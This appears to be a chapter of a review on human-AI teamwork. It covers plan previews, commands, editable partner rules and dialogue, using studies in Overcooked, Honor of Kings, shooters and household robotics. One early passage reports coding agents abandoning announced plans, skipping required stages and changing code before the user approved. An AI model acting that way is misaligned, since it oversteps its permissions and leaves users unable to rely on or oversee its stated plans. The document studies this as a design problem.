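A preview is most misleading when the partner replans without telling the user. The user keeps planning around an intention the partner no longer has, as happened when the cook in Counter Circuit dropped subtasks it had just announced. In the two-strategy game, the user expected the cook to deliver seven times in ten. If a preview shows that the cook will fetch onions, the user should believe it only if previews are right more than 70 per cent of the time. At exactly 70 per cent, the two strategies are equally likely. If a partner often replans silently, its previews can be right less often than that even if every one was true when it appeared.

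The external predictor partly avoids this problem because it makes a new prediction at every step. But it predicts less than a second ahead, and a user who has already crossed the kitchen because of an earlier prediction gains little from the new one.

Written plans last longer, so they have more time to become outdated. In a set of web puzzles that tell the agent when it has succeeded, Magentic-UI changed its plan in 53 per cent of tasks. It is designed to ask the user to approve such changes. *LoLBench* (2026), a test of coding agents on large software projects, has a failure category for agents that state a reasonable plan and then depart from it without justification. *AgentLens* (2026) found that coding agents skipped required stages or acted before getting approval in 11 of 32 reviews, sometimes changing the code before the user had approved the plan. Software that blocks the agent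 until the user approves is evidently more reliable than an instruction to wait.

An agent may drift from its plan during a long task. *From Plan to Action* (2026) examines how closely programming agents follow the plans in their instructions, including when the plan is repeated to them at intervals.

A designer could make the plan binding, so the partner keeps to it even when a better one turns up, or let the partner change the plan as long as it announces each revision. Suppose a change in the kitchen makes a new plan six steps faster. Reading a notice takes the user two steps, and acting on the old plan after the partner has abandoned it wastes 15.

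| What the cook does | Gain from the new plan | Reading the notice | Wasted effort | Compared with keeping the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the plan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes it silently | +6 | 0 | −15 | −9 |
| Changes it and gives notice in time | +6 | −2 | 0 | +4 |
| Changes it and gives notice too late | +6 | −2 | −15 | −11 |

With these invented figures, announcing revisions is better than keeping the plan only if at least 74 per cent of the notices arrive in time. A cook whose user is usually at the far end of the kitchen should probably keep to its plan. If the plan has become impossible or dangerous, the cook has to change it however late the notice is.

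A binding plan can also prevent the user from fixing mistakes in it. In He and colleagues' experiment, nobody could revise the plan once the agent had started, so people who realised during the currency task that a transaction was missing could not add a step for it. One participant wanted to plan, test, observe and then return to planning.

Announcing revisions also has drawbacks. Twelve people tried Magentic-UI in an hour-long study. Some wanted changes to the plan to be more visible, but some also thought it excessive to have to approve a change they had just requested. Three were disappointed that the system had not taken in their own changes to the plan. One newcomer was "quite lenient on the plans" because they lacked an exact mental model of the system. Such a user may approve revisions as readily as the original plan.

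Several participants also wanted to leave the agent working in the background. In that case, telling the user about a change of plan helps only if the agent waits for an answer or the user checks before the new plan does harm. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends matching the safeguard to the risk. An agent could log routine browsing for the user to check later, but would generally need approval before transferring money or deleting files. The same rule could also apply to changes of plan, so an agent might switch to another website and leave a note, but stop and ask before buying a different product.

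None of these studies compares binding plans with announced revisions using the same partner, though Pandya and colleagues' experiments come closest. The robots in their navigation task kept to the strategy they had explained, while the maze robot watched the human's first moves and switched strategy if the human seemed to have chosen another. Explanations made the first game faster in both tasks, but the tasks differed in too many other ways to show whether keeping or switching strategies was better.

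A partner can also commit to part of a plan and leave the rest open. The landmarks in the maze game specify who stands on which button and who takes which jewel, but not every movement in between. An automated cook could likewise commit to delivering the next soup without committing to a route. It could then walk around a human in the way and still keep its commitment, and would need to announce a revision only if it was no longer going to deliver the soup.

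If the partner revises its plan, the display has to show what changed. When a user's edit in Cocoa makes the later steps incoherent, the system replaces them with new ones. Some participants wanted to keep the old steps because their results could still be useful. In a kitchen, users who saw "I'll deliver" crossed out beside "I'll fetch onions" would know which of their own plans they had to change.

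## Commands as a way to steer and to learn

A user who sees "I'll fetch onions" on a preview may want the automated cook to deliver instead. A command lets the user change the plan, and the cook's response also shows something about how it works. If the cook switches to delivering at once, it evidently puts orders ahead of its own plans. If it carries on fetching onions, it may have judged the order a bad one or failed to understand it.

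How much the user learns depends on what they ask for. Suppose they think the cook is equally likely to obey orders or to ignore them. If it is already standing beside the onions and they ask for an onion, it will probably fetch one either way, so they learn almost nothing about whether it obeys. If they ask for a dish, an obedient cook might fetch it nine times in ten, while one that ignores orders might fetch it only one time in ten. Seeing the cook go for a dish would then raise the user's estimate of the probability that it obeys from 50 to 90 per cent. The drawback is that the team may not need the dish.

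### A place, an event and a time limit

In *Honor of Kings*, players can drag a signal button onto a small map to show teammates where to go and what to do. *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games* describes a system that turns these signals into commands for agents, and agents' plans into signals for people. Each command has a place, an event and a time limit. The place is one of 144 squares on the map. The event is what to do there, such as killing the dragon, and can involve any of 103 characters, monsters and buildings. The time limit is 20 seconds, because expert players completed about 80 per cent of such moves within that time.

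The agents' own proposals come from a neural network that the researchers trained on recordings of players in the top 1 per cent. The network learned to predict where a player would be 20 seconds later and what they would be doing there. The agents therefore propose the kind of move a human expert would make, whereas some Hanabi agents give hints that only copies of themselves understand.

Every 20 seconds, each agent chooses between its own proposal and any it has received. A selector scores them all, roughly as follows:

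value = expected rewards on the way + 2 × expected rewards after arrival

The rewards come from things like gaining gold, killing enemies and damaging towers. The full version also counts the discounted value of later commands. Suppose a player calls an agent to the dragon, and the agent estimates that it will lose 1 point on the way and gain 4 there. Points gained on arrival count double, so going to the dragon is worth 7. The agent's own plan to clear some enemy soldiers would earn 2 points on the way and 2 on arrival, for a value of 6, so the agent goes to the dragon. If an enemy turns up there and the expected gain drops to 3, going to the dragon is worth 5, and the agent ignores the call.

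An agent that accepts a command goes to the place but then does whatever it judges best there, which may not be what the player asked for. The researchers thought it impractical to design a separate reward for every possible event. In training, they rewarded the agent only for getting closer to the place, on top of the game's usual rewards:

bonus = distance to the place before a step − distance after it

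The weight on this bonus controls how obedient the agent is. With a very high weight, agents carried out nearly every command but won far fewer matches, because the commanded move was not always good and sometimes got them killed. The researchers chose a weight at which agents completed 82 per cent of commands and still won about half their matches against the best existing agents.

### Thirty players and three kinds of teammate

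The researchers recruited 15 players from the top 1 per cent and 15 more ordinary players from the top 30 per cent. Each player joined four agents of one type against a team of five. Silent agents, which always made up the opposing team, followed their own plans and neither sent nor accepted commands. Random agents picked a proposal at random, and selecting agents used the selector. The players did not know which type they had, and the agents could communicate only with the human.

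| | Silent | Random | Selecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches won, ordinary players | 23% | 5% | 37% |
| Matches won, top players | 42% | 28% | 54% |
| Response to commands, ordinary players (1 to 5) | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Response to commands, top players (1 to 5) | 2.2 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Overall rating, ordinary players (1 to 5) | 2.7 | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| Overall rating, top players (1 to 5) | 2.5 | 1.2 | 4.5 |

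A team with silent agents differed from its opponents only in having a human in place of one agent, and it won less than half its matches. Top players with selecting agents overcame this disadvantage and won more than half. When two or three top players shared a team, all the win rates fell, but selecting agents still did best and random ones worst. Teams with three top players won 8 per cent of their matches with silent agents, 3 per cent with random ones and 18 per cent with selecting ones.

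Players thought the random agents responded to commands slightly more reasonably than the silent agents, but liked them much less overall, evidently because some responsiveness did not make up for losing.

Selecting agents followed 73 per cent of top players' commands and 61 per cent of ordinary players'. Top players followed 78.5 per cent of the selecting agents' proposals and ordinary players followed 73 per cent, which is about as often as players follow each other. They followed only 36 and 41 per cent, respectively, of the random agents' proposals. People could therefore tell sensible proposals from poor ones without hearing any reasons.

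Commands went both ways, so the experiment cannot show whether teams won more because the agents listened to the players or because the players took advice from strong agents. Some of the benefit does not require a human. In matches between teams of agents that could all exchange commands, selecting agents won 58 per cent of the time against the best earlier agent, which was about as strong as the silent agents. The researchers did not test whether players could predict which commands an agent would accept.

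### When the partner is right to refuse

The selecting agents did not follow about four in ten of the ordinary players' commands. The researchers did not report how many of these refusals were right, but the win rates suggest that the selector's judgement was good on average. Players who got no reason could not easily tell a wise refusal from a missed message or a delayed agent. Even an accepted command could look like disobedience if the agent reached the dragon and attacked something else.

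A justified refusal can mislead a player, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a player thinks an agent is equally likely to have good judgement or to miss messages often. An agent with good judgement would refuse 10 per cent of good commands and 80 per cent of bad ones. An agent that misses messages would ignore 40 per cent of both kinds. The player calls the agent to the dragon, and it does not come.

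The player thought the call was a good one, so the agent's refusal lowers the player's estimate of the probability that the agent has good judgement from 50 to 20 per cent. The agent was right to refuse, and if the player had noticed the three enemies near the dragon, the same refusal would have raised the estimate to 67 per cent.

When an agent disobeys a command, a reason as short as "Three enemies there" would let the player check the map and see what the agent takes into account. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that a reason increased trust in a disobedient teammate. Without reasons, a player may stop sending useful commands or send the same one repeatedly.

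### Editing the partner's rules between rounds

Players of *Honor of Kings* could redirect an agent for 20 seconds, but could not change how it made decisions. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* tested an editor that let people rewrite their partner's rules. The researchers had first tried passing onions across a counter to an AI cook trained by Carroll and colleagues. This was the better plan, but the human had no way to explain it to the cook. The cook stood still for about 80 per cent of the remaining time, and the team scored nothing. When the human adapted to the cook's habits instead, the team scored 40.

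In the experiment, 50 people played four rounds of Overcooked-AI in each of two kitchens. One was Forced Coordination. In the other, Optional Collaboration, the cooks could work alone, but a soup that mixed onions and tomatoes earned 50 points instead of 30, and sharing ingredients made it easier to cook. The researchers divided the participants into five groups of ten:

- One group edited the cook's decision tree between rounds.
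- One saw a tree that the AI had revised after up to five minutes' training on their play.
- One saw a tree that never changed.
- One played with the same unchanging tree but could not see it.
- One played with a neural network that had trained with many different partners, and saw no explanation.

The trees started with two or three possible outcomes. Editors could expand them to 16, change the conditions and actions, and set the probability of each action. For instance, an editor could add a rule that sent the cook to get a dish whenever the human was holding an onion. Editors could take as long as they liked, and they saw the result in the next round.

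In Optional Collaboration, editors had higher best scores than people who only saw the unchanging tree, and did not differ significantly from the neural-network group. In Forced Coordination, the neural-network group beat all the others, although some editors eventually scored higher than anyone in that group. Seeing the tree without being able to change it gave no measurable advantage over not seeing it.

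The comparison with the neural network is somewhat unfair to editing, because the editors began with a weaker partner. In simulations of Optional Collaboration, the tree scored 171 points and the network 295. Two simple hand-written cooks scored 408 there by sharing ingredients. No group came close to that score, so there was plenty of room for a better design.

Editors also improved significantly over the four rounds in Optional Collaboration, as did the group whose AI revised its own tree. Editors may have learned how the cook worked by changing a rule and watching what happened. But the other group improved without choosing the changes, so the editors' scores may have risen because their AI partners got better. A prediction quiz after the last round could have separated the two explanations, but the researchers measured scores, workload and opinions instead.

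Editing also suited some people much better than others. Participants who already knew decision trees improved more in Optional Collaboration. The editor's usability score averaged 58, but some people rated it above 75 and others below 35. A user who finds trees confusing might do better with a few simple settings.

### Choosing how the partner behaves

McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, gave people settings of this kind. Before each round, a player could set an automated cook to "Encourage", "Neutral" or "Discourage" for two jobs, delivering dishes and putting onions in pots. The cook needed no new training when a setting changed, because it had practised with many different settings. Its reward in training was

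r′ = R + Σ ωₖ nₖ

where R is the team's usual reward, nₖ is the number of times the cook did job k itself, and ωₖ is the setting, which the cook could observe. In the experiment, ωₖ was 1 for "Encourage", 0 for "Neutral" and −1 for "Discourage".

The delivery setting also covered putting soup in a dish. On "Encourage", a cook that did both jobs would gain 3 points: one for the team's delivery and one for each job. On "Discourage", it would lose 1 point overall. It would still earn the team's point if the human delivered the soup, so it had good reason to leave both jobs to the human. But the settings only changed the cook's incentives, so a player could still see it do a job they had discouraged.

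The 116 participants each played in two kitchens, with three versions of the cook. They chose the settings for one version. The computer chose random settings for the other two, displaying them for one and hiding them for the other. After each round, the participants rated the cook on 21-point scales.

After allowing for the team's score and the kitchen, players rated the cooks with visible settings about two points more predictable than the cook with hidden ones. Choosing the settings made no further difference to predictability (0.01 points), but players rated the cook 0.9 points more effective and 0.8 points more enjoyable to work with when they had chosen its settings.

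Players also marked the cook down more for seeming to stray from its settings when they had chosen those settings themselves. For each point by which they thought it had strayed, they rated it 0.73 points less effective if they had chosen the settings and 0.55 points less effective if the computer had. Letting people choose a setting that the partner only partly follows may therefore disappoint them more than only showing them the setting.

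Before the last round in each kitchen, players could choose any of the three versions, and most favoured the one they could control. In three of the five kitchens, they tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, even when another combination scored at least as well on average. McDonald and Gonzalez interpret this as a preference for a predictable partner. The players may also not have known which settings scored best, since they had played only three rounds with their own choices, and dividing the jobs is a natural guess in a kitchen with two cooks.

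### Fixed menus and free speech

Many shooting games have a command wheel with a few orders, such as "attack" or "retreat". Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *F.A.C.U.L.* that such orders are too vague because they don't specify a target. Their system lets players of *Arena Breakout: Infinite* tell an AI teammate to "take cover behind that tree" or "clear the second floor".

The system turns the player's speech into text. A small language model then identifies the action and the target and produces a confidence estimate. If the confidence is low, a larger model instead writes a short program from built-in actions. Another component looks for the target by comparing the player's words with labels and images of objects in the game. It also takes into account the player's position and the direction they are facing. The teammate then acts and replies aloud.

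The system chose the right response to 87.2 per cent of 2,550 commands from 100 sessions, taking about 0.6 seconds on average. At that accuracy, it would misunderstand about three commands in a typical session of 25. Players may tolerate such an error when asking for a bottle of water, but not in a gunfight.

Wei and colleagues also asked 24 players to compare playing with F.A.C.U.L. to using a command wheel, playing with human strangers and playing alone. The players preferred F.A.C.U.L. for interaction, carrying out commands and efficient teamwork, and the wheel came last on most questions. However, the researchers had chosen frequent players who had already used F.A.C.U.L., which probably favoured it. They asked which option helped most with winning but did not report win rates.

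The spoken commands in the comparison could specify a target and the wheel's could not, so the result does not show that speech itself is better than a menu. A fixed vocabulary can also be specific, as in the *Honor of Kings* system, where 144 places and 103 possible targets give almost 15,000 combinations. Dragging a signal onto the map may also be quicker than describing a spot in words, if the player has a hand free.

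A menu also helps people understand their partner because it lists what the partner can do. With free speech, they discover those limits only when a command fails. F.A.C.U.L. could not count down for a player because it had no built-in action for counting down. It could also fail to understand "Go to the richest building", and could not find "the second window from the left on the second floor". Someone who has just seen it find a medical kit on a sofa might reasonably expect it to find a window too.

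F.A.C.U.L. sometimes gave the kind of reason for refusing a command that the agents in *Honor of Kings* did not. When a player asked for the key to a guest room, the teammate replied that the key cost 900,000, which it couldn't afford. The player could infer that it would refuse other expensive requests. When it refused to attack a member of its own team, it explained that friendly fire was banned. Wei and colleagues selected these examples to show the system working, and did not test whether players learned from them.

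The usual reply to an accepted command, "Copy that", is less useful because it confirms that the system has accepted an order but not which one. If a player asks the teammate to check the blue box on the left, the reply "Checking the blue box by the stairs" would let them correct a mistake before the teammate sets off. Settling a misunderstanding may take a two-way conversation, which is harder to have during a fight.

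Free speech can also tempt users to micromanage, a problem that researchers have studied in a surveillance game.

### What companies and journalists report

Public claims about these systems go beyond what has been measured. Tencent's *Gamers Have a New Teammate* (2025) presents F.A.C.U.L. as an ally that can "actually think" and tell more than 17,000 objects apart. That count is Tencent's own, and recognising an object is only part of following an order. Wei and colleagues, most of whom work for Tencent, describe a more limited system that can combine only the actions its designers built in.

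In *The future of gaming, or 'just a tool'?*, the journalist Scullion (2025) describes trying Ubisoft's Teammates, a technical demonstration with two robot companions called Sofia and Pablo, at the company's Paris office. Scullion told Pablo to get ready to shoot a guard and wait for the order. Pablo replied that it was waiting, and fired when told to. Giving an order in two stages lets the player check that a companion has understood before a mistake can do any harm.

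Scullion thought the demonstration worked surprisingly well and found the delays short, but did not time them or count errors. One of the quoted orders also shows that an agreeable reply is weak evidence that the robot understood. Scullion told Sofia to go right and distract the guards so that Pablo could flank them, also on the right. Sofia said "No problem" and offered to cause a ruckus, without asking whether both robots were meant to go the same way. Scullion may have misspoken or misquoted the order, but a human teammate might well have asked.

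Krafton, the developer of PUBG Ally, ran a two-week public test in June 2026 in which players of *PUBG: Battlegrounds* teamed up with a voice-controlled partner called Ella. According to the company's press release, which the Taiwanese site 蕃新聞 carried as *《絕地求生》開啟「PUBG Ally」AI 夥伴測試，迎來 CPC 共同遊玩新時代！* (2026), Ella responds very quickly to orders to move or collect equipment, and for strategy it also uses the state of the game and the conversation so far. The release gives no figures for speed or accuracy. If the description is right, a player who finds that Ella collects equipment reliably has learned little about how well it will handle a strategic order.

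On the day the test opened, Allan (2026), in *'I look forward to the comedy that this feature will produce'*, reported that many players were sceptical or mystified, or expected to be amused. These early reactions reveal more about players' expectations than about Ella's performance. The AI and Games Conference programme lists a talk, *From NPCs to Teammates* (2026), on lessons from testing Ally with real players, but gives no results.

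In *크래프톤 "AI 봇 너무 잘하면 이용자가 싫어해…사람 같은 캐릭터 목표"*, 곽 (2026) reports that the head of Krafton's AI research for games said players dislike bots that are too good. The company is therefore developing its AI partner, Ally, at a range of skill levels, from a bot that just fills an empty place to one as skilled as a person. A player who has learned which orders a weak version can carry out may have to test them again on a stronger one.

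## Dialogue: asking, answering and agreeing on a plan

A player who sends an AI teammate to a blue box and hears only "Copy that" doesn't know which blue box it will go to. In a dialogue, the player can ask about this or anything else that is puzzling, whereas status messages, explanations and previews contain what a designer expected users to need. The player and the AI can also check that they mean the same thing and agree on who does what.

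Suppose the automated cook walks away from a pot that still needs an onion. In this invented exchange, the brackets show what each remark does. "Why did you leave that pot?" the user asks (question). "A soup's ready, and I'm closest to the dishes," the cook replies (reason). "So I should fill the pot on the left?" (check). "No, the one on the right" (repair). "Right-hand pot, got it. Shall I do all the onions while you deliver?" (confirmation, then proposal). "Yes, I'll deliver until I say otherwise" (acceptance and commitment).

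The user now knows why the cook left, which pot to fill and what the cook will do next. But the exchange is 50 words long and would take about 20 seconds to speak at an ordinary 150 words a minute. In a version of Overcooked-AI that runs at five steps a second, that is enough time for five soups to cook one after another. Typing the user's 28 words at 40 words a minute would take 42 seconds, more than half of an 80-second session.

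### Checking that both sides mean the same thing

The check, the repair and the confirmation are examples of grounding, as described in Clark and Brennan's *Grounding in Communication* (1991). Two people ground a remark when they establish that the listener has understood it well enough for their current purpose. The listener gives evidence of understanding, perhaps by nodding, repeating part of the remark or acting on it. If the user picks up an onion and heads for the right-hand pot, the cook needs no spoken confirmation.

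People need more evidence that they have understood each other when a mistake would be more serious, and the medium affects how they give that evidence. Saying "mm-hm" takes almost no effort, but typing it means taking a hand off the controls. People who communicate by text may therefore skip checks that they would make in speech.

*Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes real examples with a household robot that could both start conversations and respond to them. In one trial, the robot asked a participant to open a package using the scissors on the coffee table. The participant replied that there were no scissors there, and suggested that the robot fetch them and open the package itself. The robot said it could bring the scissors but not use them, and the participant agreed to do the cutting. The participant had corrected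 the robot's mistake about where the scissors were and learned a limit of its abilities, and the two had agreed on how to divide the work.

Another participant, who was packing a toy car in a gift box, offered to smooth the tissue paper under the car if the robot would hold it. The robot asked for help with the lid instead. When the participant repeated the request, the robot apologised for being unable to tie the ribbons. Its replies were polite and fluent, but it had not understood which step the participant was talking about.

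### What people ask

In *The Shoutcasters, the Game Enthusiasts, and the AI* (2021), Penney, Dodge and colleagues studied what people want to know about a player's strategy in *StarCraft II*, a game in which players build bases and armies and fight for territory. They took 1,024 explanations from 16 commentators' live commentary on ten professional matches and sorted them by the question each one implicitly answered. They also had ten pairs of students watch a replay and work out its key decisions. The students, who believed that one player was an AI although both players were human, asked each other 202 questions.

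The table's examples come from the kitchen instead of *StarCraft*. The commentators' percentages are shares of 1,349 answers, because some explanations answered more than one type of question.

| Type | Example | Commentators' answers | Viewers' questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | "What is it carrying?" | 44% | 73% |
| What could happen | "Can it serve that soup in time?" | 28% | 8% |
| How to | "What should you do when both pots are full?" | 17% | 4% |
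| Judgement | "Was that a good move?" | 8% | 4% |
| Why | "Why did it put the onion down?" | 2% | 7% |
| Why not | "Why didn't it take the soup?" | Under 1% | 3% |

The commentators had little time to explain players' reasons. To explain why a player was building air defences, they had to connect something the player had seen earlier with an attack that might come later, while new events kept interrupting them. They often described the current situation and what might follow, and left the audience to infer the reason. Sometimes they gave a general rule instead. One said that a player facing certain enemy units needs more fighters and so gets fewer workers, which also explains why this player was not making workers.

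The students could pause and rewind the replay, so lack of time does not explain why they asked so few "why" questions. They may have seen little point in asking, because their partner was watching the same replay and had no special knowledge of the player's reasons. The totals also depend heavily on two of the ten pairs, who asked 140 of the 202 questions. One of those pairs asked 13 of the 21 "why" and "why not" questions.

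About half of those 21 questions came after the students saw something they hadn't expected or didn't see something they had expected. This suggests that why questions are rare but often come just after an observer's mental model has failed, when a good answer could help most. Lim and Dey had earlier found much more demand for reasons, especially when a system behaved unexpectedly.

People also ask household robots more about facts than about reasons. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025), 100 people watched short videos or read reports of robots doing chores and gave 1,893 questions they would want to ask. About 21 per cent concerned details of what the robot had done, 13 per cent concerned its abilities, and just under 10 per cent were why questions. Only 29 were about what the robot would do next, perhaps because the participants did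 not have to work around it.

The participants also rated how important it was for a robot to be able to answer each question. "Why" questions had the second-lowest average rating of the 12 categories. The highest-rated category was questions about how the robot would handle problems or make sure it worked correctly, such as "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" The answer would help the user predict what the robot will do in a new situation, whereas the reason for a past action may not apply again. Newcomers to robotics asked more about simple facts, and people with more experience asked more about difficult situations and how the robot made decisions.

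### Answering why and why not

A why question usually implies a comparison. "Why did you fetch a dish?" could mean "instead of an onion" or "instead of leaving it to me". According to Wachowiak and colleagues, people expect the answer to address an alternative, even though only 28 per cent of the why questions they studied named one. A robot could guess the alternative from the scene. If someone asks why it packed an orange, for instance, it could compare the orange with the other fruit on the table.

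The automated cook that always takes the nearest open job can answer such a question if it has a record of the situation, the options it considered and the reason for its choice. Suppose it recorded that the dishes were three steps away and the onions five. If the user meant "instead of an onion", the cook can say, "The dishes were closer. I'd have fetched the onion if I'd been standing nearer to it." The second sentence answers the why-not question by giving a change that would have reversed the choice. The system can find such a change by rerunning the decision with different distances.

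If the user meant "instead of leaving it to me", the answer is "I don't take your position into account." The user learns much more from this about how to work with the cook, but they might never hear it if the system assumes they meant the onion. In a dialogue, they can correct the system by saying, "No, I mean why didn't you leave it to me?"

One approach stores a robot's activity logs in a searchable database. When the user asks a question, the system retrieves the relevant entries and a language model turns them into an answer. This works only if the log contains the necessary information. A record that the cook fetched a dish is enough to answer "What did you do?" but not "Why?" If the policy is a neural network, even a complete list of actions and their probabilities might not show the reason. The language model can still produce a fluent answer, but that answer may be false.

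### How people word their messages

Designers also need to know how people will talk to an AI partner. In Allison, Luger and Hofmann's *How Players Speak to an Intelligent Game Character Using Natural Language Messages*, 18 high-school students played *Minecraft* with a companion that seemed to learn from what they did and said. A hidden human played the companion, so the students could write whatever they liked without the limits of a real system.

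Players sent 186 messages, about ten each, which varied in grammar, purpose and style. How they behaved and wrote depended on how human they thought the companion was and how much they wanted to interact with it. Designers therefore can't assume that all players will write the same kind of message, or will want to talk to the companion at all. The study shows what players might say to a capable companion, but its companion was played by a hidden human, who can cope with unclear messages that software couldn't handle.

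People may also change how they speak because they know their partner is an AI. *Understanding human-machine team communication from an explainable-AI perspective* (Roig Vilamala, Furby and colleagues, 2025) found that people in scenarios such as disaster relief tended to give AI teammates explicit orders but send human teammates vaguer messages that relied on shared understanding. Language models recognised the explanatory purpose of these messages as well as humans did, so people may be more explicit than they need to be. However, recognising that a message asks for a reason is easier than working out which pot "that one" refers to.

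Time pressure makes it even harder for partners to agree on what their words refer to. *GPTNT* (2026) tests AI models on a game in which one player can see a bomb and the other has the manual for defusing it. It cites research showing that people under time pressure speak more simply and can fail to allow for what their partner knows. The player with the bomb might say "Cut the red one?" without mentioning that there are two red wires. The partner can catch this by asking "Which red one?", but not if it can only accept or refuse.

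### Two-way messages in a shared kitchen

In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether messages help when both partners can see the whole scene. Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe and intend, and it is mutual when each partner does this with the other. The researchers paired people with an AI cook in a burger-making version of Overcooked. The kitchen was a narrow ring, so the cooks could easily block each other. Several burgers shared ingredients, which made it hard to tell from a single action which order a partner was working on.

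A small language model, GPT-4o mini, controlled the cook with the help of hand-written rules. In half the games, the model also reviewed the human's actions and any messages every 75 time steps, then wrote a short summary of the human's habits, such as a preference for urgent orders. The cook used this summary to adjust its plans.

Each of the 68 participants played three games with this inference and three without it. The researchers divided them into four groups according to who could send messages. The cook could write messages of fewer than ten words, while humans could click one of 11 buttons, such as "We need lettuce". The table gives the average of each player's best score with each version of the cook.

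| Who could send messages | Players | Without inference | With inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18 | 177 | 181 |
| Human only | 17 | 176 | 169 |
| Cook only | 17 | 169 | 170 |
| Both | 16 | 164 | 165 |

Teams in which both the human and the AI could send messages scored lowest, about 15 points below teams that could not communicate. The researchers report that messaging had a statistically significant effect on score, although the gap is smaller than the 20 points one beef burger is worth. Teams with two-way messaging also had more missed orders, wrong dishes and fires than teams in which only the human could send messages.

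Messaging may have caused the gap by distracting people. Participants said that sending messages added to their workload, and most of those who received messages found it hard to pay attention to them. Most people who could send messages averaged fewer than one per game, so clicking buttons can't have taken much time, but they may have lost time deciding whether to send anything or glancing at the cook's messages. The groups also contained different people, so some of the gap may reflect their skill.

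The cook's inference had no significant effect on the team's score. However, when the cook was inferring players' habits, they agreed more strongly that it understood them. They also felt that they understood the cook better, but this difference was very small. The feeling of being understood increased in all four groups, including the one with no messages, so it did not depend on two-way communication. Players said they judged the cook's understanding mainly by whether its actions fitted with theirs.

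Some players looked for regular sequences, such as the cook always following a certain task with the same next one. Others looked for a division of labour, noticing for example that it cooked beef while they chopped lettuce. A few who read its messages said they had avoided jobs it was already doing, but some also noticed that the messages did not match its actions.

The experiment tested two-way messaging but little conversation, because players had no button for asking why the cook had done something or for proposing how to divide the work. Players also took no prediction quiz. The result does show that adding a message box to a fast game can make a team slower, even if the players barely use it.

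### Looking at the chat or at the scene

A conversation on a screen competes with the task for the user's visual attention. *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (Oveisi and Manjunatha, 2026) measured this by tracking the gaze of 13 people as they explored a simulated building, avoided fire and rescued victims. Each person played three sessions of up to 15 minutes, two with help from a language model and one without.

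Victims lost health as the player moved, but the game normally hid how much they had left. Pressing a key showed their health for five seconds and gave the player directions from the language model, in either a single sentence or a short briefing. Rescuing a healthy victim earned 10 points, choosing a decoy lost 10, and picking up someone who had already died lost 20.

With help, players rescued more victims per step and earned more points, but they did not save significantly more victims in total. So they probably gained many of the extra points by avoiding penalties. The players with help also saw information about victims' health that was otherwise hidden, so the experiment can't separate the value of this information from the value of the language model's advice.

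When players had help, they spent less time looking at the scene and more time looking at the chat. The drop was about 60 per cent smaller for players the researchers classed as "experts" than for "novices". The experts also moved their eyes around the screen more when they had help. Oveisi and Manjunatha interpret this as a habit of checking the advice against the scene.

This is plausible, but the study did not include deliberately wrong advice, which would have shown whether the experts caught more errors. The researchers grouped people by their scores on tests of tracking moving objects and finding shapes, so "expert" means someone who did well on attention tests, not an experienced rescuer. With only 13 people, a few unusual players could also have a large effect on the comparison.

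The help was also more limited than a conversation, because players could request guidance but not ask their own questions. A dialogue would probably take more attention, since users would also have to compose questions. Speech would let them keep their eyes on the scene, but they would still have to think about what to say.

### When talk helps to divide the work

Messages are more valuable when partners cannot see what the other is doing. In *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue* (Groholski, Gu and Gopalan, 2026), software agents cook together while new orders arrive. Each agent estimates how likely every possible division of the work is, using Bayes' rule:

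P(division | history) ∝ P(division) × Π P(actions | situation, division) × P(messages | division)

Π means the agent multiplies the terms for every time step so far. A message therefore counts as evidence in the same way as an action. A language model estimates how likely the partner would be to say that message under each division.

An agent speaks when it is sufficiently unsure, according to the rule

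−Σ P ln P ≥ ε ln n

The left side is the entropy of its estimates, n is the number of possible divisions, and ε is a threshold between 0 and 1. Suppose there are two possible divisions, the agent thinks one is 80 per cent likely, and ε is 0.6. The entropy is 72 per cent of its maximum, so the agent says who it thinks is doing what. If its partner replies "I'm making the salad", and that reply is nine times as likely under the division the agent favours as under the other, the estimate rises to 97 per cent. The entropy falls to about 18 per cent of its maximum, so the agent stays silent.

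Communicating helped agents that could see only part of the kitchen finish an average of 18 time steps sooner, but it made little difference when they could see all of it. The average speed-up was 0.585, so a job taking 30 steps with messages would take about 48 without them. The benefit generally grew as more orders queued up.

No humans took part, and the agents lost no time by sending messages. The agents also couldn't ask questions, negotiate or correct misunderstandings. Groholski and colleagues note that their rule for speaking may not account for what a partner already knows. The results are good evidence that communication is more valuable when information is hidden, but they do not show whether it would still benefit a human who had to spend time reading and answering the messages.

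People benefited from the conversations in Yu and colleagues' household experiment, in which 18 participants each completed a task with two versions of a robot. The tasks were opening a package and pouring its contents into a bowl, assembling a toy car, and packing a gift. Each trial lasted 20 to 30 minutes, and participants spent most of that time on a couch, where they could do their own work.

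The more successful version gave each step to whichever partner had the lower cost. In simplified form, the costs were

robot's cost = expected time, including time lost to failures

human's cost = α × expected time / p

Here α is the weight on the human's time relative to the robot's, and p is the chance that the human will agree to help, which the robot estimated from the tone of their earlier conversation. Suppose α is 3 and a step would take the robot 150 seconds and the human 20. If p is 0.6, the human's time counts as 100 seconds (3 × 20 / 0.6), so the robot asks for help. If the human sounds reluctant and p falls to 0.3, it counts as 200 seconds, and the robot tries the step itself. Humans could also insist on who should do a step, and the robot explained when it could not comply.

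This version completed 78 per cent of the tasks, compared with 28 per cent for a robot that relied on a language model alone. It also asked for help more often, and the humans did 40 per cent of the steps, up from 18 per cent. The share of its requests that people accepted rose from 55 to 86 per cent as they discussed them.

The better version succeeded more often partly because it had learned from simulations which steps it could do, while the other version often took on steps it could not perform. But the robot also needed a way to ask for help. In tests with simulated humans, it did especially poorly when only the human could start a conversation, and slightly worse when only the robot could start one than when both could.

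In *Analysing Explanation-Related Interactions in Collaborative Perception-Cognition-Communication-Action* (2024), humans and robots worked together to clear dangerous objects from a simulated area. Teams that exchanged more messages tended to do better. The messages may have helped, but teams that found more objects may also have had more to report.

### How fast the task can be

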